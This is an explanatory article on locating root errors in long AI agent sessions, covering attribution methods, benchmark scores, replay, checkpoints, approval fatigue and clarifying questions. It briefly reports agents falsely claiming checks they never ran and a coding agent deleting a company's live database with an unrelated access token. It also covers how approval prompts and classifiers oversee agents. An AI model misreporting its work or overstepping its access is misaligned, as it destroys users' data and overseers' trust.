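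4. It ranks the remaining suspects, keeps at most three, and considers for each whether fixing it would have led to the right answer. Finally, it checks the steps around its choice.

In the travel session, this method should trace the budget back through the manager's plan to the lodging note, provided the model recognises the note as suspect.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method, RCTA, that puts particular emphasis on the instructions one agent gives another. It divides the trace into segments, and a language model summarises each one and lists steps that may matter. RCTA then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of these steps, along with any earlier instructions that apply to them. In a final call, the model compares what an agent did with what it had been told to do. The root step is the instruction if it already contained the error, or the agent's own step if the agent departed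 from a sound instruction.

In one coding session, an instruction at step 27 asked for a new parser (code that reads text in a particular format) but did not ask the agent to connect it to the function that needed it. In a detailed comparison using four models, RCTA was the only one of six methods to find this step, and it did so with every model. RCTA seems to do better in such cases because it retrieves the instructions. Among 41 sessions in which an instruction was the root step, RCTA found it 51% of the time with the retrieved instructions and 24% without them. Retrieval made no difference in the 39 comparable sessions with other kinds of root step.

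### Learning what normal sessions look like

Prompting a large model many times for each trace is slow and expensive. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, instead trained a small network on 100 successful sessions. Their method, OAT, represents each step by the internal activations of a language model, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. The network learns how these activations usually change over a successful session. For a failed session, each step gets the score

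*e*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖²

where *h*ₜ is now the step's actual representation and *ĥ*ₜ is the one the network would expect. Steps with high scores are suspects. OAT was 200 to 5,000 times faster than the prompting methods and did better than them on F1, a measure that combines how many of the flagged steps are errors with how many of the errors are flagged.

Training OAT doesn't require labeled errors, but an unusual step can be correct and a false premise can look ordinary. The lodging agent's note, for example, had the same form as a correct one. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested how well OAT with Qwen3.5-9B found the exact root step, it scored only 16.7% and 10.1% on the two parts of Who&When.

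The paper's own method, SOAP, learns from failed sessions in which the errors haven't been marked. It first scores how unusual each step is, then passes those scores back from later steps to the earlier steps they rely on, using the model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on earlier text. SOAP scored 47.6% and 34.5% on the same tests, but it needed some labelled sessions to choose its settings.

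Models may also have useful information that they fail to put in their answers. In Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step in 14.3% of the shorter Who&When sessions with the best prompt. A simple classifier using the model's activations found it in 47.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but does not express it. That may be part of the explanation, but the classifier was also trained on labelled failures, so it could have learned which kinds of step annotators tend to choose.

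### Replaying a session with a correction

The most direct way to test a suspect step is to correct it, let the session continue from there and see whether the session succeeds. This test is called counterfactual replay, and it follows Who&When's definition of the decisive step.

Replay is often impractical. Yeh and colleagues point out that it requires extra runs and an environment that developers can restore to its state at any step. A closed test environment for coding may allow this, but a travel website's prices will have changed, and a sent email can't be taken back. Someone also has to write the correction, and if it contains too much of the answer, the session may succeed even when the corrected step didn't cause the original failure.

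Replay is also difficult to interpret because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose that three steps are equally suspect. If the right one is corrected, the agent succeeds 60% of the time. If a harmless one is changed, it still succeeds 30% of the time, because a new attempt sometimes goes better. One successful replay raises the probability that the corrected step was the cause from 33% to only

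(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.3) = 50%

Distinguishing these success rates reliably takes about 40 replays of each kind. Setting the model's randomness to zero may not solve the problem, since the sharded conversations varied widely even then. A failed replay is ambiguous too, because the agent may have made a new mistake after the correction.

For these reasons, most methods use a model to predict how the replay would turn out instead of running it. This takes far less work, but the result is another judgement by a model.

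### How often models find the right step

When Who&When appeared in 2025, even the best reasoning models found the exact step less than 15% of the time, according to Yeh and colleagues. Results have since improved. Rafi and colleagues report that FALAT found it in 46.0% of the shorter, automatically generated sessions and 29.1% of the longer, hand-crafted ones.

Newer models do about as well with a plain request. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the faulty step in 43% to 52% of the shorter sessions and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. These percentages match test sets of 63 and 28 sessions, so the best and worst models on the longer sessions were only four sessions apart.

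Accuracy is much lower on *LongRCA Bench*. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods on all 1,140 sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and on a fixed subset of 200 with other models. ECHO, the strongest of the existing methods, takes a vote among several model-generated analyses of the trace. The table shows exact-step accuracy.

| Method | All sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Subset, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Subset, GPT-5.6 Sol | Subset, Kimi K3 |
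|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 7.6% | 7.5% | 17.0% | 11.0% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 7.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| FALAT | 2.8% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 18.0% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 20.5% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 31.5% |

Stronger models helped the simple methods a good deal but hardly helped RCTA, whose share of guesses within five steps of the root rose only from 41.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 42.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. FALAT's poor result with the weaker model suggests that a long chain of judgements needs a model that is good at each of them, because a root step dropped at an early stage will be hard for later stages to recover.

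RCTA often retrieves the right passage but still chooses the wrong step. In one version of the test, the passages it retrieved included the root step in 63% of sessions, but its final answer was correct in 28%.

It is unclear how much session length contributes to the low scores. With the same model, the five methods other than RCTA scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on Who&When, where the median session has 10 steps, compared with 145 in *LongRCA Bench*. But the two collections also differ in their tasks and in how their agents are organised, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the gap in scores does not isolate the effect of length. On *LongRCA Bench*, RCTA scored 34.8% on sessions of up to 63 steps and between 18.5% and 23.6% on longer ones, with no steady decline after the first drop. Qi and colleagues found a clearer decline in their tests, with existing methods falling from between 35% and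 50% on short sessions to below 15% on the longest.

Finding the first error is also harder than judging individual steps. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 sessions as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the labels but correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of sessions. With reasoning turned off, its first-error accuracy was 70.0% on questions about Wikipedia articles but 53.2% on harder web research, while a small Qwen model's fell from 59.2% to 29.2%. The research sessions were also longer, with an average of about 6.5 agent steps compared with 3.6, so the drop could come from length as well as difficulty.

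Nearly half of those sessions had succeeded, so this test is closer to the situation of a user who only suspects an error. The models tended to label too many steps as correct, so a reviewing model's report of no errors is weaker evidence than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

### When people disagree about the right answer

The main objection to these scores is that the target is unstable, since *LongRCA Bench*'s annotators often disagreed about the root step. Of the 185 pairs who chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. In about a third of all pairs, the annotators explained the failure differently and blamed different agents, and the median distance between their chosen steps was 42.

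Comparing RCTA's score with 100% is therefore misleading. A fairer comparison uses the 294 sessions with more than one annotation. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly picked one annotator's label per session at random, RCTA matched it 23.5% of the time on average, while two people matched each other 40.3% of the time. RCTA is still clearly worse than a trained person, but much of its distance from a perfect score reflects disagreement between people. RCTA's answers also vary between runs. On a panel of 30 sessions, two runs chose the same step 50% to 57% of the time.

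The ranking of the methods is more dependable than the scores. RCTA had the highest exact-step accuracy in all 10,000 of the random selections.

Qi and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. When three annotators judged whether each step contained an error, kappa was 0.538, which is moderate. It was lower, at 0.378, for judgements of whether the agent had later repaired an error or kept relying on it. A method that makes both judgements therefore has to reproduce answers on which people only partly agree.

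Agreement on the critical step was much higher in the collection they built for testing, with a kappa of 0.91 for customer-service sessions and 0.67 for coding. The annotators had more help, including details of how the result had failed and suggestions from three language models, which may have drawn them towards the same answer. The coding figure also excludes the 24 sessions, out of 110, in which no two annotators agreed. Even so, the customer-service result suggests that people can agree about where a session went wrong if it is fairly short (these averaged 29 steps) and has explicit rules.

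Exact-step accuracy is best understood as agreement with a careful human reading. The researchers did not replay the sessions with the chosen step corrected, so it doesn't show how often the correction would have made the session succeed.

### What an inexact answer is worth

A reviewer may not need the exact step. RCTA's guess was within five steps of the root step in 37.4% of sessions. Reading five steps on either side of the guess means reading 11 steps, or 7% of an average trace. A random window of that size would contain the root step about 7% of the time, so RCTA gives a person a much better place to start. But if those 11 steps look sound, the known error must be somewhere else, and the user has no reason to trust the rest of the session.

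Combining methods produces a longer list of guesses that is more likely to include the root step. In the 200-session subset, four models, each using six methods, gave up to 24 guesses per session, and at least one guess was exactly right in 144 sessions (72%). This is a best case, because somebody still has to check up to 24 guesses and recognise the right one.

A diagnosis can also help the agent. Qi and colleagues gave an agent feedback on its failures and let it try the same tasks again. The published percentages imply that it had failed 57 of 264 tasks. It then completed 28 of them with feedback from TRAJDEBUG and 24 with feedback from a model that had only read the trace and looked for the critical error. Locating the error more accurately seems to have helped a little. They did not test a second attempt without feedback, so some of both gains may have come from trying again.

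In a more realistic test, the researchers collected feedback from old failures and gave it to an agent working on new tasks. TRAJDEBUG's feedback helped the agent complete about ten more of 176 tasks. Feedback from the simpler diagnosis improved results in retail, made no difference in coding and worsened results in airline bookings. A developer who turns a wrong diagnosis into a general rule can therefore make an agent worse.

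Reading the steps can also help a model choose between attempts, even if it doesn't identify the step where an error began. Fan and colleagues had models choose the best of eight attempts at each research question. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning chose a correct attempt 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its labels for the individual steps. Choosing the most common answer was correct 49.1% of the time. At least one attempt was correct in 77.4% of cases, so the model still missed many correct answers.

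### Agents that check their own work

A user could ask the agent to check its own session, which takes little effort and can catch slips such as the arithmetic mistake in the food allowance. The agent is less likely to catch a false premise, because it reads the evidence with the premise already in its context. The verifier in the travel session missed the lodging error for this reason, and the *Contextual Drag* experiments showed a similar effect.

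A fresh session given only the request and the original evidence is a better reviewer, because it doesn't start from the agent's conclusions. A different model may be better still, although even models from different companies share many errors.

A separate verifier agent is not guaranteed to catch errors. In 102 of the 1,140 sessions in *LongRCA Bench*, annotators blamed the failure on an agent with a checking role. Agents also sometimes skip the check altogether, which was the critical error in about eight of the 86 failed coding sessions (9.3%) that Qi and colleagues labelled.

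An agent may also report a check it never made, as some did in the Villanova study. A reviewing model that relies on the agent's summary will repeat the false claim, so it should look for the tool call instead. If the agent says it ran the tests, the trace should contain the command that ran them and the output. Ordinary software can do part of this comparison without a model's judgement.

The labels in a trace can also mislead a reviewer. In one coding session described by Zhang and colleagues, step 133 appears under the computer terminal's name but contains another agent's report that it had finished the work successfully. A configuration file that the task required was missing, and later checks did not detect this. A reviewer, human or model, who mistook the entry for terminal output would have treated the agent's claim as evidence of what the computer did.

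## The case for checkpoints during the work

Most of the checks described so far take place after a session has ended. By the time the session in the lodging example ended, the agent's false total had passed through a recommendation, a budget and a finished itinerary. Someone who looked at the shared notes at step 80 would have had five short entries to compare with one search result, and correcting them would have required few other changes. Checkpoints are planned points during a session at which someone inspects the work. They make errors easier to find because there is less work to check, and easier to correct because less later work depends on them.

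### Three things called checkpoints

Developers use "checkpoint" to mean three things. The first is a saved copy of the agent's files, notes and conversation from which the session can resume. The second is an approval step, where the agent stops before an action such as a payment or a deletion and waits for permission. The third is an inspection, where a person or another model examines what the agent has concluded so far.

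Saved state makes it easier to go back once someone has found a false premise, but it can't detect one. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed sessions, though someone would still have had to notice the fault.

A person approving an action can catch a false premise only if the premise is visible in the proposed action. Writing "$317 for 2 nights" in a shared note is neither a payment nor a deletion, so an agent that asks permission only for risky actions would have written it without asking.

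Inspection is the only one of the three aimed at the premises. It works if the reviewer compares the agent's conclusions with the evidence, since the agent's account of its progress may be wrong. In one test of a travel-booking agent, the activity log listed a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected.

### How often to check

That example comes from *When Should Users Check?* (2026) by Zhou, Roy and colleagues, who first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. The participants usually followed the same cycle. They checked whether the result was right, and if it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from that point.

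Each part of the cycle takes time, so the best schedule is the one with the lowest expected total. Frequent checks take up the user's time even when nothing is wrong, while infrequent ones leave more steps to search and redo. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a formula. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step *i* is correct and will next check at step *j*. The formula uses these quantities:

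| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | probability that the agent gets a step right |
| *c* | time to confirm the work at a checkpoint |
| *d* | time to inspect one step while looking for the error |
| *f* | time to tell the agent how to fix the error |
| *r* | time the agent takes to redo one step |
| *V*(*j*) | expected time still to come after step *j*, with the best choice of later checks |

If these values are the same for every step, the expected time from step *i* to the end of the task is

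*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *p*^(*j*−*i*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *p*^(*m*−*i*−1) × (1 − *p*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* at which the first error could occur. The first term is the check itself. The second covers the case in which every step was right and the session moves on. The third covers the case in which step *m* was the first to go wrong, so the user inspects the steps up to *m*, explains the correction, waits for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*, and continues from the last correct step. *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checkpoints. A computer can find the best schedule by starting at the last step and working backwards. The values can also differ from step to step.

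For example, one of the paper's simulations has an image-editing task with 16 steps, each with a 91% chance of being right. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3, and redoing a step takes 10. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks every four steps, the user spends 6 seconds finding it and the agent spends 30 redoing steps 2 to 4. If the user checks only at the end, finding the mistake still takes 6 seconds, but the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150. For evenly spaced checks, the formula gives these averages:

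| Steps between checks | Planned checks | Expected time for checking, diagnosing and redoing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 196 seconds |
| 2 | 8 | 126 seconds |
| 4 | 4 | 106 seconds |
| 8 | 2 | 124 seconds |
| 16 | 1 | 187 seconds |

These figures leave out the 160 seconds the agent needs to do every step once and the time to explain corrections, both of which are the same on average for every schedule. Checking every step is slightly worse than checking only at the end, and checking every four steps is much better than either.

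When errors are fairly rare, the formula implies that the best number of steps between checks is roughly

√(2*c* / ((1 − *p*)(*d* + *r*)))

which is 4.1 in this example. The square root means that if checks take four times as long, the interval should only double, and it should also double if the error rate falls to a quarter. In simulations of the 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent was right 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when it was right 99% of the time.

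### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. The researchers simulated the agent so they could control its speed and errors. Participants supervised it as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with checks on the recommended schedule and once with a single check at the end. Both versions had an error at the same point.

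Tasks took 229 seconds on average with intermediate checks and 265 without, a reduction of 13.54%. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it came late. Since faults in the Villanova study tended to enter early, these results favour checking long sessions near the start.

Each check also took 38% less time than a single check at the end, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a final check alone.

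The average saving in ordinary use may differ, because every session in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers assumed, about a third of sessions would contain none, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. Other sessions would contain several errors, making the checks more useful.

A bigger limitation is that the formula assumes users recognise an error whenever they check. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of these, which involved a hotel booking, it was unclear what counted as an error. In the other three, participants saw that something had gone wrong in the cooking game but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself. The errors in the larger study were also fairly concrete, such as an out-of-stock item that the agent hadn't replaced,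 which is easier to recognise as a problem than a price with no unit.

Missing an error at a checkpoint can be worse than not checking, because the formula treats everything before an approved checkpoint as correct. If the user in the travel session had approved the notes at step 80 and later noticed the overspend, they would have searched from step 81 onwards and never reached the false price at step 74.

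### Watching a spreadsheet agent work

Spreadsheets are a more realistic test, because a wrong formula can produce an ordinary-looking column of numbers. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called PISTA. Before starting, it shows its plan and an editable list of assumptions, such as how to treat missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and an explanation, and can ask a question or request a change. If a change affects later steps, PISTA creates a new branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two.

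Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with PISTA and another with a version that had none of these features. That version made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five parts, such as calculating expected revenue from probabilities on another sheet.

| Average per session | PISTA | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues detected | 2.12 | 1.75 |
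| Parts of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Detailed points when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People using the tool detected about six more issues across 16 sessions, and the count includes issues the tool itself pointed out. Success rates were nearly the same. The clearest benefit was that people could explain much better what the agent had done. Their requests for changes were also shorter, averaging 13 words compared with 28, because they could refer to a single step without describing the whole task again.

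Participants trusted PISTA more, and Sabouri and colleagues interpret this as trust based on checking the work. That may be right in some cases, such as the participant who noticed that an output would have been zero if they hadn't gone back to look. But another said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". If users trust a tool more but complete no more of the task correctly, they may accept more of its mistakes. The Magentic-UI study found a similar problem, since people were more confident in the wrong answers they failed to catch.

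Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Their experiment can't show this, because the ordinary agent also lacked the formulas and explanations. People might have done just as well if they had seen PISTA's whole record after the session. To separate the effect of timing from that of information, researchers would need to give both groups the same information and change only when they saw it.

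### Approvals that become routine

People who approve dozens of actions an hour may stop reading them. The largest source of data on this is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

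Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when needed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of cases. But 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and we can't tell from the data how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

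The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered users a choice between approaches, and 13% sought to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude assigned these reasons itself, so the percentages depend on its judgement.

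Later figures are stronger evidence against routine approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

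The testers worked in a test environment and had no database of their own to lose, so developers on real projects might be more careful. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which gave it a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human approval. Neither point easily explains why testers became so much less careful as the session went on.

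Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of these rejections may reflect taste or a change of mind, but the gap suggests people look more closely when they have something substantial to judge. A plan can show the premise behind twenty later commands, each of which shows only a small part of the work.

### Sound steps in a wrong sequence

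Checking short stretches can also hide errors that show up only across a whole session. Flights at $596 look fine on a budget of $1,200, and so does lodging at $634, but someone who approves each purchase separately may not notice that together they leave nothing for food. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people spent less time on each check because they considered only the latest steps. That narrow focus can also make this kind of error easier to miss.

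Reviewing the plan first helps only if users can recognise a bad plan. Sabouri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He and colleagues in which plausible-sounding but flawed plans easily misled users. Even a sound plan wouldn't have prevented the mistake in the travel session, where the agent misread one search result.

### What restoring a saved state cannot fix

Restoring a saved state removes only the errors made after it was saved. If the software in the travel session had saved its state at step 100, the restored notes would still have contained the $317. A copy from step 70 would not have contained the error, but the agent could easily have made the same guess again unless someone told it what the price meant.

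The problem is worse if the fault is in the plan or the original request, since every saved state may contain it. Zhou and colleagues note that early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. If the goal stays the same, redoing the work from even the earliest saved state repeats the fault.

A saved state also can't undo effects outside the session. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to founder Jeremy Crane's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a problem with its login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token from a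 file unrelated to the task.

The volume contained live customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so these were deleted too, and the newest backup PocketOS still had was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that the data eventually came back.

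When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later explanation may not show what caused its action, but the deletion was safe only if that guess was right, and it was wrong. Restoring the agent's conversation to an earlier step would have removed the false guess from its context, but to recover the reservations, PocketOS needed a backup that the agent couldn't delete.

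An approval request might have prevented the deletion, but only if it contained the right information. "Delete this volume?" could look reasonable to a developer who believed the agent was cleaning up a test system. A request that also included "I am assuming that no live data is stored here" would have given the developer a specific claim to check.

### Stopping for the steps that matter

To reduce routine approval, an agent could ask for permission only before irreversible actions. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared to be irreversible, according to Claude's own classification. At that rate, a 223-step session would need about two approvals, and a reviewer is much more likely to read two requests carefully than 223.

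Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. A separate automatic check, called a classifier, reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six commands that it had missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

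Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the tasks may have differed. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

These figures concern dangerous actions, and most false premises don't lead to one until late in a session, if at all. The lodging agent's note would have passed any reasonable test for destructive commands. Catching it would require a checkpoint triggered by how uncertain or important a conclusion is.

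The scheduling formula can take uncertainty into account. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues gave four consecutive steps a 75% chance of being right and the others 90% or 95%, and the best schedule placed more checks among the four weak steps. But it is hard to know which steps are weak. A developer can estimate from past sessions that an agent often misreads prices, but its average accuracy won't show that a particular price is missing its unit. An agent can help by expressing doubt about a step, but the lodging agent didn't express any.

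### Listing the premises now in force

A checkpoint can also show the user something more useful than the latest steps. It could list the premises the session currently relies on, where each came from and what depends on it. The travel session's list at step 86 might have looked like this:

| Premise | Source | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The budget is $1,200 | User's request | Every purchase |
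| The flights cost $596 | Search results | Total cost |
| $317 covers both nights | Agent's note at step 74; the search result gives no unit | Choice of lodging, money left for food |

The list covers the whole session, so it could reveal problems that a check of the latest steps would miss. After a restored state or a change of mind, the user could also see whether an old premise was still there. In the PocketOS case, an entry for the volume would have had no source listed.

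With such a list, as with the Magentic-UI interface, an agent may leave out an assumption it has taken for a fact. Requiring a source for every entry would help somewhat, because software can check whether the words "2 nights" appear in the search result the agent cites, even if the agent sees nothing wrong. Software is less able to check a premise that the agent never writes down.

There is still little evidence that lists of this kind work. PISTA showed its list of assumptions only before the work began, and 9 of the 16 participants used it. Several said it helped them notice discrepancies they would otherwise have missed. The study didn't test a list that the agent updated during a long session. Such a list might grow to 40 entries and become as tiring as a series of permission requests. A shorter version would show only the premises that are new, have no source, or support the next expensive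 step. In the travel session, this could have reduced the checkpoint to one line about the price, shown just before the planner assigned the $172 that the agent thought was left.

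## The case for asking clarifying questions

When the Magentic-UI agent compared ticket prices for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium, it assumed that they lived outside Washington State instead of asking them. A clarifying question lets an AI system check a premise with the user before relying on it. Many false premises are misreadings of the request, and often only the user can say what the request meant. Someone who reads the trace afterwards may find the assumption and still not know whether it was true, but the family could easily have told the agent where they lived.

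One question can replace a long search for the error. But questions take the user's time, and an agent that asks about everything hands much of the work back. The agent has to decide which questions are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents. The agent's beliefs, *b*, give a probability to each thing the user might want. If it acts now, it chooses the action with the highest expected benefit, *V*(*b*). If it asks question *q* and gets answer *y*, its beliefs change to *b*ᵧ and it may choose a different action. The value of the question is

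VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

where the sum covers all possible answers. The agent subtracts the cost of interrupting the user, asks the question with the highest remaining value, and goes ahead without asking if no question has a value above zero.

Suppose the aquarium agent assigns a 70% chance to the family living outside the state, and a wrong total would waste 20 minutes of their time. If it acts on its best guess, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes. Asking the family removes that loss if they can answer with certainty. If answering takes one minute, asking saves five minutes on average.

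If the agent were 97% sure, the expected loss would be only 0.6 minutes, so it shouldn't ask. But if it were about to buy non-refundable passes, and a mistake would be as bad for the family as losing 200 minutes, the same 3% doubt would mean an expected loss of six minutes. A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" doesn't account for this difference in stakes.

The answer to a clarifying question is useful only if it could change what the agent does. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose, but asking which airline they prefer would only reveal something about the user.

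Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Some of these tasks came with a short list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases or three flights, whereas in a long session the agent has to think of the possibilities itself.

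### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this with 84 task variants, each an underspecified version of a task from one of three benchmarks. They removed four kinds of information:

- the goal, meaning what the agent should produce
- an input, such as which data to use
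- a constraint, such as a limit or a rule
- context, meaning background knowledge.

The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted a message from the user that supplied the missing information, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model usually took with the full request. For comparison, some runs gave the agent the full request from the start, and others never supplied the missing information. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and condition three times, for over 6,000 runs in total.

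Each score below is the share of tasks in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas consists of short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real software.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
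| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as knowing it from the start. At 30%, only a quarter of the benefit remained, and by 70% there was none. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. A message at 10% asking for CSV, a simple table format, prevented the mistake. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

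These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" usually means after the first action. The result may not mean that an agent in a 223-step session can wait until step 22 to ask.

Scores fell more slowly with delay when the missing information was an input. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this information stays useful until about halfway through the task, partly because agents can often find the right data by exploring. The evidence for this is weak on MCP-Atlas, where providing the information 10% of the way through raised scores by 13 points over never providing it, but providing it at 30% raised them by only three. The decline on SWE-Bench Pro was more gradual.

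They explain the cost of delay with a bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

VOI(*t*) is the value of getting the information at time *t*, and *C*(*t*) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If three quarters of the actions depended on the missing information, at most a quarter of its original value is left. *C* should rise quickly when the missing information is about the goal, because a goal affects nearly everything an agent does, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

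The researchers didn't measure *C*, and the bound is too strict if taken literally. If the agent's first action depends on the goal, *C* is immediately 1, and the bound implies that learning the goal is worthless even though the agent has only one action to redo. The formula is more useful for explaining why delay tends to be harmful than for calculating the loss.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

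The paper's results contradict its abstract's claim that supplying any kind of missing information after the halfway point is worse than never supplying it. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that learned of a constraint 90% of the way through scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never did. Agents on that benchmark also scored higher with late information than with none for the other three kinds of information. On MCP-Atlas, agents given a missing input late did score lower than those never given it, 0.25 compared with 0.33, but the difference is about two cases out of 28.

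Most of the groups were small. Each case is one task variant attempted by one model, and the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 for missing goals is the difference between 14 and 9 cases out of 18. Some SWE-Bench Pro scores are higher than those for the full request, which could be chance or could mean that a separate message stands out more. A few SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one action with the full request, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which may make late answers look better than they are. On the third benchmark, a simulated office called TheAgentCompany, agents failed most tasks even with the full request, and timing made no clear difference. All four models date from 2025.

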